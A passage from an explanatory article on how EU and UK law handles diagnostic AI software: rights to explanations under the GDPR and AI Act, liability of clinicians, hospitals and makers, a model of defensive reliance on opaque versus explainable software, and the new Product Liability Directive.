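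If a model uses a table of clinical facts, a hospital could provide such an explanation without examining the model's internal workings. In the two-sign sepsis example, it could change the patient's lactate to normal, run the model again and report how far the risk fell. This is harder with an X-ray, because no simple change to the pixels corresponds to a fact about the patient. The words "actually applied" suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation would not satisfy the court.

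The man with the cough probably can't use this ruling, since a radiologist decides what happens to him. But she has to be genuinely involved in that decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. A hospital might be in the same position if its staff sent every flagged patient for a scan without looking at the films.

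The table shows how the European rules apply to the X-ray software and to a triage program.

| Rule | What it demands | X-ray software, when a radiologist reads each film | Software that ranks emergency patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Proof of performance | Applies now | Applies now if the software is a device |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Information about the system, and a person able to overrule it | From August 2028 | From December 2027 |
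| AI Act, Article 86 | A reason for the decision, including the software's role | Does not apply | Applies, probably from December 2027 |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An account of how the person's data led to the result | Only if the radiologist's reading is a formality | If the ranking effectively decides who waits |

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. Its device law requires manufacturers to provide evidence of safety and performance, and since June 2025 it has required them to monitor devices more closely after sale in Great Britain. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Article 22 of the UK GDPR but kept tighter limits on automated decisions that use health data. People can still obtain information about a significant automated decision, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result.

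### Who pays when the output is wrong

If software contributes to an injury, the patient could make a claim against the clinician, the hospital or the maker, and each claim requires different proof. As Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explainability matters*, a clinician is usually liable for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. In much of Europe, a hospital is often liable under contract, where the law typically presumes fault and the hospital has to prove it was diligent. A maker is liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

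Suppose the radiologist overrules a correct flag and the man's tumour grows for a year. To sue successfully, the man would have to show that a reasonable radiologist would not have dismissed the flag, and that the delay harmed him. The second may be harder to prove, because he might have done badly anyway. Some countries, including France and Italy, and many American states allow a claim for the lost chance of recovery. If his chance fell from 60% to 40%, he could seek compensation for the difference without proving that earlier treatment would have cured him.

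Suppose that she follows a wrong flag and a needless biopsy injures the patient's lung. Blackman and Veerapen quote the argument that a black box would leave her defenceless, because she could say only that the output seemed reasonable, and his lawyer would answer that the injury proves it wasn't. They reply that good decisions can have bad outcomes, and that a court should ask whether her way of deciding met the standard of care. They compare black boxes with clinical guidelines. About half of the recommendations in guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors can weigh them against everything else they know about a patient.

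The reply is convincing if she did weigh the flag against other evidence. Another lawyer they quote suggests that following a wrong prediction breaches the standard of care only if the reasons not to follow it were obvious enough to a professional. A rib crossing a blood vessel might be such a reason, particularly if the hospital had told her that the software often raises false alarms there. If the hospital knew about the false alarms and had not told her, the patient would have a better case against the hospital.

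Makers may escape liability because claims against them are expensive to prove. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. They expect patients to sue the doctor or hospital instead, even where the software was at fault. Product liability claims are much more common in the United States. The Supreme Court has held that federal law bars many of these claims for devices with full premarket approval, but generally not for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, as most AI devices were.

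### The Oracle and the AI Colleague

Wei and colleagues ask how liability would influence a doctor who wants only to avoid blame. They compare two extremes, an "Oracle" that gives its conclusion without reasons and an "AI Colleague" that justifies its conclusion as precisely as a doctor would.

Let $p$ be the probability that the software is right and $L$ the cost to the doctor of bearing all the liability. If she overrules an Oracle that was right, she pays $L$. If she follows one that was wrong, she can say that the software misled her and share the blame with its maker, so she pays a smaller amount, $S$. Her expected costs are

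$$\text{following} = (1-p)S, \qquad \text{overruling} = pL$$

and following is cheaper whenever

$$p > \frac{S}{S+L}$$

To limit her own liability, a doctor should follow any software that is right more than a third of the time if she would bear half the liability after following a wrong output, and should always follow the software if she would bear none. Wei and colleagues call this a new form of defensive medicine because it protects the doctor to the patient's detriment.

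The model uses one value of $p$ for every output, which is misleading for a rare disease. The X-ray software is right for about 90% of patients, but for only 18 of the 116 it flags. With a $p$ of 16%, the formula implies that the radiologist should overrule every flag. But the formula also assumes that both kinds of mistake could cost her the same, and a missed cancer usually leads to a far larger claim than a needless scan. If she followed all 116 flags, she would risk 98 claims for needless scans. If she overruled them all, she would risk 18 claims for missed cancers. Following them is cheaper if a claim for a needless scan costs her less than about 18% of a claim for a missed cancer, which is almost certainly the case. She therefore has a financial reason to follow even flags that she doubts.

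With an AI Colleague, the doctor can no longer share the blame. If she follows a wrong output, the explanation should have shown her the error, and if she rejects a right one, it should have persuaded her. Wei and colleagues assume that her chance of detecting a wrong output is $kpE$, where $k$ is her diligence and $E$ is how explainable the software is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Her chance of wrongly rejecting a right output is $(1-k)(1-pE)$. If she follows everything, her expected cost is $(1-p)L$. If she checks each output for herself, it is

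$$(1-kpE)(1-p)L + (1-k)(1-pE)\,pL$$

Checking is cheaper once her diligence exceeds

$$k = \frac{1-pE}{(1-p)E + 1 - pE}$$

The table gives this threshold for software that is right 70% or 90% of the time.

| Explainability ($E$) | Software right 70% of the time | Software right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully explainable) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

A full explanation makes checking worthwhile even for a doctor half as diligent as an ideal one, while a poor explanation makes it worthwhile only for a nearly perfect doctor. Wei and colleagues conclude that regulators should consider explainability as well as accuracy when they certify diagnostic software.

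This conclusion depends on the formula for detecting errors, which was assumed rather than measured. Under that formula, a better explanation always helps a doctor catch wrong outputs, but the experiments on clinicians did not clearly show this. If explanations don't improve detection, the doctor takes on the whole liability and is no better at avoiding the errors she has to pay for.

The blame may therefore shift to the person least able to prevent the mistake. Wei and colleagues write that once software is accurate enough to sell, explainability matters more to its maker than further accuracy, because it transfers control and then responsibility to the doctor. A vendor could add a heat map mainly to shift that responsibility.

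They offer one safeguard. The maker could be solely liable if the explanation did not match the real basis of the output and a diligent doctor could not have known. This would discourage vendors from adding unreliable heat maps, but only if somebody could prove the mismatch in court, and researchers often struggle to prove one in a laboratory. Blackman and Veerapen quote a legal argument that court experts would probably need the parameters, the training and validation data and the regulator's file, and might have to audit the system themselves. An explanation made for the doctor would be a poor substitute for that material. Bagave and colleagues propose that everyone involved in an AI-assisted decision share accountability for it, partly to avoid scapegoating, and that explanations serve as a way for them to exchange information.

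### How Europe's new liability rules deal with opacity

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and makes a claim against its maker easier to prove, since a patient may never understand how the software works. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a claim over software that a hospital installed this October would still fall under the 1985 rules.

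A patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

1. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets.
2. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
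3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The directive's preamble mentions machine learning, and cases in which a claimant would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.
4. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

The man with the cough would therefore not have to explain why the network missed his tumour. He would still have to show that a defect was likely, and one missed tumour doesn't show that, because software with a sensitivity of 90% misses one cancer in ten even when it works as its maker described. Wei and colleagues also doubt whether a missed lesion counts as a defect. The directive defines a defect as a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court might regard a miss as poor performance instead.

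Test results would help him more than a heat map of his film. If the maker's files showed that the software caught only 62% of cancers on films from portable machines, and the instructions didn't mention this, he could argue that a hospital was entitled to expect a warning. The disclosure order could get him those files. From August 2028, a breach of the AI Act's rules on information or oversight might also let a court presume a defect.

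The directive does not help a patient who sues a doctor or hospital for negligence. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with similar help for claims based on fault, but abandoned it in 2025. An opaque system may therefore become a greater legal risk for its maker than for the doctors and hospitals that use it. A hospital could take on the maker's legal risk if it substantially modified the software outside the maker's control, for example by retraining it on its own patients' data. A patient in London would not benefit from the new presumptions, because the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the older European rules.

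Few courts seem to have considered these arguments in cases about clinical machine learning, and the closest American rulings were about other questions. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a family's claim that badly designed ordering software had left a patient without the oxygen monitoring his doctor intended. The software used ordinary programming, so the dispute was about its design, not opacity. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* (2025), patients alleged that an insurer had used an algorithm to cut short their care after they left hospital. A federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract claims continue, because the insurer had stated in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.
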